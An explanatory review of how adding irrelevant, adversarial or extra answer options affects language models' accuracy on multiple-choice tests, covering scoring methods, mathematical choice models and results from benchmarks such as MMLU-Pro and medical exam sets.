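# How added, irrelevant and misleading options affect language models in multiple-choice tasks

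## How multiple-choice tests of language models work

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A multiple-choice test gives the model a question and a fixed list of answers, one of which the answer key marks as correct. The format has become a standard way to compare models because a short program can grade the answers. MMLU, one of the best-known tests, has about 14,000 four-option questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. Its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, lists up to ten options per question. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overwhelmed by Choice* that most tests have fewer than ten options, while models in practical use often have to choose among hundreds. K denotes the number of options, including the correct one.

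Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, illustrate the format with this question:

Which option best describes a renewable energy source?

- A. Coal
- B. Oil
- C. Solar
- D. Natural gas

Here K is 4, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

### Three ways to read the answer

**Letter scoring.** The prompt contains the question and the lettered list and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator looks up the model's probabilities for the next token and compares only those of A, B, C and D. If C has the highest, the answer counts as right. The model writes nothing. To turn the four numbers into a distribution over the list, evaluators usually divide each by their sum:

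$$P(\text{C} \mid \text{list}) = \frac{p(\text{C})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})+p(\text{C})+p(\text{D})}$$

**Text scoring,** which the literature calls cloze scoring, leaves the list out of the prompt. The evaluator appends "Coal" to the question and records how probable the model finds that continuation, then starts again from the bare question with "Oil", and so on. An option made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ gets the average log-probability

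$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The sum is divided by n because each extra token adds a negative number to it, so a plain sum favours short options. Some evaluators also correct for how probable the option's text is without the question.

The order of the options cannot matter under text scoring, because the model never processes them together (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*). For the same reason, adding a fifth option doesn't change the scores of the other four, and it can cause an error only by outscoring the right answer. Under letter scoring, the whole list is in the prompt when the model computes each letter's probability, so an added option can change every score. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, test both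 formats and a hybrid that puts the list in the prompt but scores the full text of each option.

**Parsed answers.** The model writes a reply, sometimes after reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought), and a program searches the reply for the choice. The search rules differ between studies. *ABCD* (2026) looks for the phrase "answer is" in replies to MMLU-Pro. If that fails, it tries several fallback rules, the last of which uses the reply's final sentence, and if those also fail it picks an answer at random. For most models, over 95% of replies matched the first rule, but for two DeepSeek models only 70–80% did. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) marks a reply invalid if it contains no letter, several incompatible letters, a refusal, or a letter that is not on the list. An unreadable reply can therefore be scored correct by chance in the first study but not in the second.

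### Why the readings disagree

The gap between the two probability formats can be large. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families in both formats, without worked examples in the prompt. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by text. Lee and colleagues argue that a "which of the following" question makes little sense without its options, while continuing a scene resembles what models do in training. Putting up to ten worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap but often did not close it.

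Text scoring also mixes how likely a text is as language with how likely it is to be the answer, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) pointed out. A common but wrong word can therefore score higher than a rarer, correct one.

Letter scoring works only if the model connects each letter to the text beside it, and some small models choose by position in the list instead (position bias). Abbas and colleagues tested SmolLM2-135M on HaluEval, which pairs a correct answer with a fabricated one. The model scored 97.5% when the correct answer was always first and 0.5% when it was always second, so the high score came almost entirely from a preference for the first option. Scored by answer text instead of letters, it got 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

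The scoring method can even change the direction of an effect. When the same researchers stored the weights of the larger SmolLM2-1.7B at 4 bits per number instead of 16, its HaluEval accuracy rose by 9.8 points under averaged text scoring and 0.8 points under summed text scoring, but fell by 13.6 points under letter scoring.

Both probability readings can also differ from what the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) traced part of the mismatch to chat habits, such as opening a reply with "Sure" or a refusal, so that the letter comes later or never. On MMLU, *Look at the Text* (2024) measured 30.2% for Gemma-7b-Inst from first-token probabilities and 50.8% from its written answers, though for Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 the two figures were 53.2% and 53.6%. The problem also appears in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it a prompt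 that quoted a multiple-choice item and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with five numbers as the permitted answers. In their worked example, the model put nearly all its probability on the letter A because it was about to answer the quoted item. The five numbers together received about five parts in a trillion. Dividing by their sum still produces a normal-looking distribution that doesn't show the failure. They recommend adding up the raw probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens before dividing, and distrusting the score when the total is low.

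Parsing can also produce large errors, although it seems safer because it uses what the model actually wrote. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching across 36 models with the verdicts of a separate judge model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on multiple-choice tests by 23.8 points but did not lower Gemma-3 27B's. Only 0.5 of Qwen's lost points came from replies in which the parser found no answer. The rest came from answers that it extracted but failed to match to the key. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma scored higher than Qwen on MMLU by pattern matching but lower by human judgement.

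Parser errors can distort measurements of how the number of options, K, affects accuracy. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 27.9 points on four-option MMLU and by 37.7 points on MMLU-Pro. A naive comparison of the two tests would therefore attribute about ten points of parser error to MMLU-Pro's harder questions and longer lists of options.

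### Kinds of option

In the energy question, "Solar" is the gold answer, the option marked correct in the answer key. The other three options are distractors, the term for any wrong option. Suppose a test writer now adds a fifth option.

Suppose a question asks for a renewable energy source and the correct answer is "Solar". "Propane" would be an ordinary distractor, because it is wrong but on topic, and a model with a weak grasp of "renewable" might choose it. "Tuesday" would be an irrelevant option, neither right nor plausible, and it should not affect the model's choice. "Clean-burning natural gas, a green energy source" would be an adversarial option, because it describes a fossil fuel in words meant to draw the model away from "Solar". An option can also become adversarial without being reworded. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* picks one of the existing wrong options for each question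 and adds a cue to the prompt saying that a source chose it.

Irrelevant and adversarial options are both distractors, since both are wrong. The categories are not always clearly separate, and an added option can easily be correct by accident. For example, adding "Wind" as a fifth option would give the question two right answers. Researchers who add options have to check for this, or some of the measured drop in accuracy will come from correct answers being marked wrong.

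### Signal and noise

The model gets the question right when the gold answer scores higher than the strongest distractor. Lin and colleagues call the gold answer's score minus the strongest distractor's score the gold margin. Signal is the evidence that favours the gold answer, here whatever the model has learned about sunlight and fuels that the word "renewable" activates. Noise is whatever raises the score of a wrong option, such as a favoured position, a common phrase, or wording that echoes the question.

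Cho and colleagues split a score into two parts by computing it once normally and once with the question replaced by an empty string. The score without the question is the choice-driven part, and the difference between the two scores is the question-driven part. Suppose the correct answer is "Solar", but without the question "Natural gas" leads it by 1 nat (the unit of natural logarithms), or odds of about 2.7 to 1. If restoring the question shifts the balance 3 nats towards "Solar", the gold margin is 3 − 1 = 2 nats and the model answers correctly. If the question shifts it by only 0.5 nats, the margin is −0.5 and the model picks "Natural gas".

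In tests of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the choice-driven part contributed more than the question did to the top option's lead over the runner-up in roughly 20–40% of decisions when the prompt listed the options, and in 50–60% under text scoring. These shares are not error rates, because the choice-driven part can also favour the correct answer. For example, "Solar" is the only option on the list that is not a fossil fuel, which is a hint even without the question.

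A new option can cause a wrong answer by scoring higher than the correct one. If the prompt lists all the options, the new option can also lower the correct answer's score or raise the score of another wrong option.

### Noise in the list and noise in the prompt

Much research on distraction studies irrelevant text around the question rather than added answer options. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added unhelpful material to prompts from eleven datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a 2025 model, averaged 77.8 on clean prompts, 70.8 with a random document added, and 48.0 with passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

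Extra text in a prompt can mislead a model, but an added option is also a possible answer. Lin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of longer prompts from that of more options by padding prompts with up to 7,520 tokens of neutral text while keeping the options fixed. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose by an average of 6.4 points on HotpotQA, used here as a passage-selection task, and fell by 3.6 points on MIMIC, a medical diagnosis task. Lengthening the list from 5 to 160 options did far more harm. On HotpotQA, the same model scored 83.0% with 5 options but only 19.5% with 160, and on MIMIC its score dropped from 85.0% to 9.0%.

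The contrast is striking, but the padding was unusually harmless. It was one short paragraph, repeated, which stated that it had no bearing on the question. The experiment shows that length alone does not explain the collapse. It cannot show that surrounding text in general is harmless, and the Gemini figures suggest that it isn't.

### Where long lists occur

Customer-service and voice assistants have to sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "add timer" or "play music". *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models with prompts that listed 7, 60 or 117 labels, depending on the dataset. Two other common tests, BANKING77 and CLINC150, have 77 and 150 labels. Models trained on a test's labels can score well even when the list is long. *DeepOpen* (2026) trained models this way and reached 94.1% on BANKING77 and 98.0%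 on CLINC150. One component of DeepOpen is a decision model, which reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, so there is no written reply to parse.

Medical coding is harder because hospitals must translate diagnoses into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has thousands of entries. A single clinical note may need dozens of codes, according to *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026). A common solution is to shorten the list first. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a trained model narrows the codes to ten candidates, and the system calls a language model only when another model predicts that it will help.

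Software agents choose among tools in the same way. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, the model receives the user's request with the names and descriptions of all available tools and picks one based on these (*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, 2026). *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites stress tests with 49 to 741 tools in which performance dropped by 7% to 85%. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), descriptions of 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens per turn, and those of 2,000 tools no longer fitted into the prompt. A search step shortened the list beforehand but kept the needed tools only 65% of the time with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. When the search drops the right tool, the model receives a list with no right answer.

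Search engines use language models to rerank results by choosing the most relevant passage among those that a faster method has retrieved. The options are whole paragraphs. In the reranking task that Lin and colleagues built from the MS MARCO search dataset, each passage was about 80 tokens long, and a list of 160 passages took up nearly 13,000 tokens.

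## Why one right answer is harder to find among many wrong ones

A longer list of options lowers accuracy for two reasons. A blind guess is less likely to pick the correct answer, and each added distractor is another wrong answer that the model might score above the correct one. Only the second reason reflects how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Three simple mathematical models of these losses make similar predictions for four options but very different ones for a hundred.

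### Know or guess

Suppose a language model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. (Lower-case k is this share, and K is still the number of options.) It gets every known question right and one in K of the others:

$$A(K) = k + \frac{1-k}{K}$$

If a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions (k = 0.8) and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 90% with two options, 85% with four and just over 80% with a hundred. Accuracy cannot drop below 80%, because extra options only make a correct guess less likely.

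Rescaling the score removes the guessing part. Chance-normalised accuracy is

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score, whatever K is. A raw score of 70% becomes 0.4 with two options and 0.6 with four. Under the know-or-guess model, the numerator works out at k(1 − 1/K), so the result is k at every list length. If chance-normalised accuracy falls as the list grows, the model has lost more than its lucky guesses.

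Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. With distractors of mixed difficulty, EXAONE-4.0-32B, a 2025 model, scored 81.2% with four options, or 0.75 after correcting for chance. If it had known the answers to 75% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 75% with 100 options, but it scored 14.0%.

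Educational testing uses a similar formula, the three-parameter logistic model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks. The score starts at a floor of 1/K for the weakest test-takers and rises with ability. The algebra is the same, except that k now depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, object that such models do not explicitly represent the choice among alternatives. The formula depends on the number of wrong options but not on their content.

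### Noisy scores

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, represents the choice as a comparison of noisy scores, one for each option. Distractor scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the gold answer's score scatters around a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The model chooses the option with the highest score.

Suppose the gold answer's score comes out at x. Each distractor falls below x with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so all K − 1 distractors fall below it with probability Φ(x) to the power K − 1. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the accuracy:

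$$P(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the normal density. The exponent makes long lists hard. A gold score that beats 99% of distractors has a 97% chance of beating every distractor when there are three, but only a 37% chance when there are 99.

As a list grows, the best distractor's expected score rises while the gold answer's average score stays the same. With d′ = 2, the gold answer averages 2 at every list length. The expected best score is 0 for one distractor, 0.85 for the best of three, 1.49 for the best of nine and 2.50 for the best of 99. In a list of a hundred, the best distractor therefore typically outscores the gold answer, and accuracy falls to 32%, although each distractor on its own would score below the gold answer 92% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that language models' gold margin also shrank when they added options.

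The integral can also be used to calculate d′ from a measured accuracy. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models 2,000 trivia questions with four options each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) got 97.5% right (d′ = 3.31), Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) got 94.5% (d′ = 2.85), and the base version of Llama-3-8B got 80.4% (d′ = 1.91). Cacioli did not test longer lists, but if these d′ values held at K = 100, Llama-3-8B-Instruct would score about 77% and the base version about 29%, widening the gap between them from 17 points to 48.

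There are reasons to doubt that they would hold. Cacioli also estimated sensitivity (d′) from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own freely written answers, and got 1.39 for the Llama instruct model and 1.97 for Mistral, reversing their order. Scores near 100% explain part of the mismatch, since a small change in accuracy there changes d′ a lot. The estimate also depends on which wrong answers are used. Correct answers were clearly more probable than randomly sampled wrong ones, with sensitivities of 1.7 to 3.4, but in most conditions they were no more probable than wrong answers that the model itself had produced.

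The assumption of equal noise also failed, because the scores of correct answers varied more than those of wrong answers in all 42 conditions that Cacioli tested. Unequal spreads make the calculation harder but still possible. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives a general version of the integral. In this version, the ideal chooser compares how likely each score is under the two distributions instead of simply taking the highest score.

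### Telling the two models apart

The know-or-guess formula can fit well over short lists of options even when it is wrong. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) fitted it to four language models. Each question described a synthetic dataset and several recipes for training a small neural network on it, and asked which recipe would work best. With K at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the formula fitted all four models with an R² of at least 0.94 (1 is a perfect fit). They suggest interpreting the fitted k as the model's real judgement.

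However, the K = 1 point can't test the formula, because every answer is right when there is only one option, and the formula gives 100% whatever k is. Suppose the true accuracies followed signal detection with d′ = 1, which gives 100%, 76%, 63%, 49% and 34% at the same five list lengths. Know-or-guess would fit those numbers with k = 0.36 and an R² of 0.93, but the R² would drop to 0.83 without the K = 1 point. The fitted curve would also predict 37% at K = 100, where the true figure would be 8%. A high R² up to ten options is weak evidence for know-or-guess.

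A model's second choices are a sharper test of whether its errors come from guessing or from noisy scores. If every error is an unlucky guess, the second choice is also a blind guess and is right one time in K − 1, where K is the number of options. If the scores are noisy, the correct answer often ranks second. With d′ = 2 and four options, the second choice would be right after 73% of errors, compared with 33% for blind guessing.

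Swets, Tanner and Birdsall ran this test on people and reported in 1961 that second choices in a visual detection task were better than chance, but not as good as the simplest signal-detection model predicts (recounted in Solomon 2007, *Contrast discrimination*). To explain this, they proposed that stronger signals are also noisier. Attempts to replicate the result have been mixed. Solomon analysed detection data from three people. Two matched the result, but the second choices of the third, Solomon himself, looked like blind guesses. *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* reports that 67% of second choices were right in a touch experiment with three intervals. That is between the 50% expected from guessing and the roughly 78% predicted by equal-noise signal detection.

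The test is easy to run on language models, because letter scoring already ranks all the options. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) applied a related idea to questions that Gemma-2-9B and other models had answered wrongly in their own words. Some of these errors were near misses, meaning that the model picked the right answer in at least three of four orderings once it saw the options. In a ranking of candidate answers computed from the model's internal activations, the right answer had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for other errors. If a model either knew the answer or guessed, we would not expect the right answer to rank just behind a wrong one.

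### Luce's choice rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a third account in 1959. Each option has a strength, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total strength. If every distractor has strength 1 and the gold answer has strength v, then

$$P(K) = \frac{v}{v + K - 1}$$

If v = 9, the model picks the gold answer 90% of the time with one distractor, 75% with three, 50% with nine and 8% with 99.

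Letter scoring normalises its probabilities in the same way. Luce's rule is equivalent to a noisy-score model with Gumbel-distributed noise. Very high scores are more common under this distribution than under a normal one, so a long list is more likely to contain a wrong answer with an extreme score, and accuracy falls further under Luce's rule than under signal detection.

The rule is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by that of a wrong one:

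$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln v - \ln(K-1)$$

Luce's rule gives a straight line with a slope of −1 when log-odds are plotted against ln(K − 1). It also implies that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, did not hold in the decision model described next.

### The option-count law

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, let the slope vary and measured it:

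$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - c\,\ln(K-1)$$

One study tested Laya, a small open decision model, both as released and after the researchers had trained it further on support-ticket topics. For each text, they shuffled the wrong options once and then added them one at a time, so each longer list contained all the shorter ones and only the number of options changed. They used four pools of labels: 12 support-ticket topics, 12 kinds of request to a human-resources (HR) department, those 24 labels combined, and 35 labels from five sources.

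The slope c was between 0.68 and 0.88 in all eight combinations of model and pool, and in five of them its uncertainty interval excluded 1. At a slope of 0.75, 99 distractors lower accuracy as much as about 31 would under Luce's rule. The table compares this law with the three models, each set to give about 90% accuracy at K = 2.

| Accuracy (%) | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
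| Know or guess, k = 0.8 | 90 | 85 | 82 | 80 |
| Signal detection, d′ = 2 | 92 | 82 | 67 | 32 |
| Option-count law, c = 0.75 | 90 | 80 | 63 | 22 |
| Luce's rule, v = 9 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 8 |

The law predicted accuracy well for lists moderately longer than those it was fitted on. When fitted on lists of up to six options, its predictions for K = 7 to 12 were off by 0.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 points when the slope was fixed at 1. In the 24-label pool, its predictions for K = 16 to 24 were off by 1.2 points, compared with 6.7 points for a rule that subtracts a fixed number of points each time K doubles.

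The slope also held for new questions. Khan and colleagues took it from the support-ticket topics, measured only two-option accuracy on the HR requests, and predicted accuracy at every other list length. The average error was 0.3 points for the further-trained model, which had not been trained on the HR labels, and 0.7 for the released one. This would let a developer use one two-option test to estimate how much a longer list would lower accuracy.

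The law did not hold for the 35-label pool. Above K = 12, it overestimated accuracy by an average of 5.4 points for the released model and 11.1 for the further-trained one. At K = 35 it predicted 50% and 69%, but the models scored 42% and 54%. Part of the error arose because only K = 2 and K = 4 were available for estimating the slope. Using the slope from the support-ticket topics cut the average error to 0.9 and 3.8 points, but the further-trained model still scored 10 points below the prediction at K = 35. That model's accuracy at K = 35 also varied widely, from 80% on the support tickets to 31% on another group of texts whose labels it had also trained on.

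The evidence has considerable limits. Khan and colleagues tested two versions of one encoder on short English texts that another AI model had written and labelled. They drew distractors at random and did not test labels chosen to be confusable. They describe the law as a fit, not a derivation, and it does not show that a large chat model would have the same slope. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) notes that accuracy declines at different rates for different classifiers and datasets, which is another reason for caution.

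### Why the errors overlap

A general result explains why the curves differ so much. For a given question, let u be the share of all possible distractors that the gold answer outscores. If a test writer draws K − 1 distractors at random, and the scores do not depend on what else is listed, the gold answer beats all of them with probability u to the power K − 1. Overall accuracy is the average of that quantity:

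$$A(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[u^{K-1}\right]$$

*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) derives how expected accuracy changes with the number of classes, for classifiers that score each class separately. Scoring the text of each answer option meets this condition, but scoring the option letters may not.

At K = 2, accuracy is the average of u, so a two-option test cannot show how u varies across questions. That variation determines how accuracy changes as options are added. If u were 0.9 for every question, each distractor would have an independent 10% chance of beating the right answer, and accuracy would fall from 90% at K = 2 to 73% at K = 4, 39% at K = 10 and 0.003% at K = 100. If u were 1 for nine questions in ten and 0 for the tenth, the average would be the same, but accuracy would stay at 90% however many distractors were added, because they would win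 only on questions the model already gets wrong.

Khan and colleagues attribute their slope to the unequal strength of the distractors. A few confusable ones cause most of the errors, so the effective number of distractors grows more slowly than K − 1. But unequal strength alone can't explain the slope. They drew distractors at random, so a newly added option was as likely to be confusable as any earlier one. The curve flattens when several distractors would each make the model miss the same question.

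One possible source of such overlap is noise in the gold answer's score, because an unusually low score loses to many distractors at once. A signal detection model with d′ = 2 produces an average slope of 0.79 between K = 2 and K = 10, even with no differences between questions or between distractors.

Mixing easy and hard questions has a similar effect. Suppose a model follows Luce's rule exactly, with v = 99 on half the questions and v = 4 on the other half. Its overall accuracy would be 90%, 77%, 61% and 27% at K = 2, 4, 10 and 100. That is close to the option-count law even though the slope for each half is exactly 1, so an accuracy curve alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

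Models' errors on similar distractors also overlap. In the question about renewable energy, where "Coal" is already an option, a model that correctly rejects it will almost certainly reject "Lignite" and "Anthracite" too, because the same knowledge rules out all three. A model that wrongly accepts one has already missed the question, so the others can't make its result worse. Three unrelated distractors would give a model three separate chances to go wrong.

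Signal detection can quantify this. If d′ stays at 2 but all the distractors share half of the variance in their scores, so that they tend to be high or low together, the gold answer still beats any single distractor 92% of the time. But the expected best score among 99 distractors drops from 2.50 to 1.77, below the gold answer's average of 2, and accuracy at K = 100 rises from 32% to 57%.

The benefit comes only from distractors that resemble one another. A distractor that resembles the gold answer lowers accuracy more than an average one does, because its score is closer to the gold answer's, which makes d′ smaller.

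## What happens when a few options are added

In experiments on short lists, the know-or-guess formula estimates how much accuracy a model would lose only because it makes fewer lucky guesses. Few of the researchers below applied the formula, but comparing its estimate with each measured loss shows how much of the loss needs another explanation.

### MMLU-Pro and the move to ten options

By mid-2024 the leading language models were scoring 86–87% on the four-option MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They removed 5,886 questions, 42% of the original test, that most of eight small models had answered correctly, and added about 5,200 new ones, largely science and engineering problems. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote extra wrong options to bring each question up to ten, and human experts removed any that were in fact correct, including 1,953 from the MMLU questions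 alone. The finished test averages 9.47 options per question.

Scores fell by 16 to 33 points. GPT-4o dropped from 88.7% to 72.6% and Llama-3-8B from 62.7% to 35.4%. Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of this, since the know-or-guess formula would put the two models at 86% and 55% with ten options. The rest could come from harder questions or from more competition among the options. Wang and colleagues changed both and never varied the number of options alone, so their results can't show which mattered more. Removing the easy questions would have lowered scores even with four options.

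MMLU-Pro also has many more problems that need calculation than MMLU does. Step-by-step reasoning added 1.5 points to GPT-4o's score on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

MMLU-Pro scores depended less on the wording of the prompt than MMLU scores did. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 wordings, a model's score typically varied by 4–5 points on MMLU, and by as much as 11. On MMLU-Pro it varied by about 2 points, and by at most 3.7. The longer lists of options may have reduced this variation, but so may the expert review, which removed hundreds of faulty questions.

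Leading models now score about as high on the harder MMLU-Pro as they did on MMLU in 2024. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.8% on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly. In 2024, also answering directly, GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro and 87.2% on MMLU.

### The same questions with two to ten options

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, compared the same questions with different numbers of options, a comparison MMLU-Pro lacked. They took 1,413 of MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions and deleted wrong options at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two options, leaving the questions and correct answers unchanged.

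The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, both date from 2024. The main experiment concerned training, so five copies of each model had first been trained on other MMLU-Pro questions, one for each list length. The table shows averages over the five copies. The chance-normalised figures are calculated from the accuracies.

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 8 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy (%) | 78.7 | 69.4 | 63.1 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
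| Llama-3.1-8B, chance-normalised | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-7B, accuracy (%) | 71.5 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, chance-normalised | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Llama lost 12.7 points and Qwen lost 15.1 when the number of options rose from four to ten. The know-or-guess formula predicts losses of 6.1 and 7.2 points, so about half of each drop is due to fewer lucky guesses and the rest to competition from the added distractors. The low normalised scores at K = 2 partly result from training, because copies trained on long lists of options did badly when given only two.

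These losses are roughly half of the 27 points that Llama-3-8B lost between MMLU and MMLU-Pro. This suggests the harder questions and the longer lists contributed about equally to that drop for small models, although the comparison is loose because the models and their training differ. The accuracies also decline more gently than the option-count law predicts. The log-odds slope in this table is about 0.5, compared with 0.68 to 0.88 for the small decision model that Khan and colleagues based the law on.

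### One to four distractors in medicine

In the broadest experiment on short option lists, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. The questions come from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), the US medical licensing exam (MedQA), and real cases published by the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) that ask what the doctor should do next.

They showed the correct answer beside one distractor, drawn at random from the question's original wrong options, and then beside two and three. MedQA has enough options for a fourth. The 15 open models answered 1,200 questions from each set, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400. (In a separate part of the study, which a later section covers, they removed the correct answer.)

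| Accuracy (%) | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, average of 17 models | 76.6 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| MedQA, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.5 | 52.1 | 44.8 | 38.0 |
| MedQA, Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.1 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| MedQA, GPT-5.2 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| JAMA cases, average of 17 models | 71.1 | 59.3 | 52.5 | – |
| JAMA cases, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.4 | 46.1 | 38.7 | – |
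| JAMA cases, Qwen 2.5 72B | 78.8 | 68.3 | 61.3 | – |
| JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 78.5 | – |

Each added distractor lowered the average on every set, and the second distractor usually lowered it more than the third. Guo, Yan and colleagues interpret this as models losing the signal among competing answers. They did not correct for chance, however, and fewer lucky guesses would produce much of the average fall. The 17 models' average fell 19 points on MedQA between K = 2 and K = 5, and the know-or-guess formula predicts a fall of 14. On the JAMA cases it fell nearly 19 points between K = 2 and K = 4, and the formula again predicts about 14. Competition explains a larger share of the fall for the strongest model, GPT-5.2, from late 2025. It lost 11.5 points on the JAMA cases, and fewer lucky guesses explain only 5 of them.

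Larger models lost fewer points as distractors were added. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14 points with the second distractor and another 7 with the third, while the 72B version lost 7 and then 4. The difference was much smaller on the JAMA cases, where the 1.5B model lost 14 points with the second distractor and the 72B model lost 10, and each lost about 7 more with the third.

Part of this apparent resilience comes from measuring in percentage points. When the odds of a right answer fall by the same factor, a model with accuracy near 100% loses fewer points than one near 50%. Measured in log-odds, the 72B model was only slightly more resistant to added distractors than the 1.5B model, despite being nearly fifty times larger. Between K = 2 and K = 4, the log-odds fell by 0.89 nats for the 1.5B model and 0.79 for the 72B model on MedQA, and by 0.88 and 0.85 on the JAMA cases. For random guessing,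 they would fall by 1.10.

The difference between exam questions and real cases is larger for GPT-5.2, whose log-odds fell by 0.59 on MedQA but 0.90 on the JAMA cases, about as much as the smallest Qwen's. The MedQA figure is imprecise because GPT-5.2 got fewer than 20 of the 400 questions wrong at K = 2. Still, the contrast makes sense if GPT-5.2 can recall many exam answers, since a distractor would have little effect on those questions.

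### Why step-by-step reasoning did not help

Guo, Yan and colleagues also had every model reason step by step before it chose. At K = 4, this raised average accuracy by 0.6 points on MedMCQA and 0.7 on MedQA, but lowered it by 2.0 on the JAMA cases. Reasoning first did not consistently reduce the accuracy lost when distractors were added. Between K = 2 and K = 5 on MedQA, Llama 3.1 70B lost 14.3 points when it answered directly and 11.3 when it reasoned first, but Qwen 2.5 72B lost 15.7 when it answered directly and 17.1 when it reasoned first.

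They suggest that models overthink questions that only require recalling a fact, and that real cases differ from the text models were trained on, but they tested neither idea. A simpler possibility is that reasoning helps most when a model can derive the answer, as in the calculations that MMLU-Pro added. If a model doesn't know which symptom separates two diseases, reasoning for longer won't supply that fact.

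Some individual results are odd and should be interpreted cautiously. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points on all three sets at K = 4. It lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by 30 points on MedQA, although the 4B and 14B versions improved. These erratic changes seem to be due more to the prompts, or to how these models respond to them, than to anything about medical reasoning.

### Cases where extra options cost little

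*A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (Ram and Qian, 2024) reports a test of ChatGPT on about 13,000 questions from MedMCQA. ChatGPT got about 60% right, and adding a fifth option lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. Ram and Qian concluded that ChatGPT treats every question as open-ended and looks at the options only to make its final choice. If so, an extra option would hurt only when the model has to guess.

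The size of the loss fits this explanation, since the know-or-guess formula predicts a loss of 2.7 points for a model that scores 60% with four options. But Ram and Qian inferred the mechanism from reading ChatGPT's responses and did not test it. They also don't describe how they made the fifth options, which may have been weak. The 17 medical models scored an average of 4.6 points lower on MedQA with five options instead of four, about twice the loss the formula predicts.

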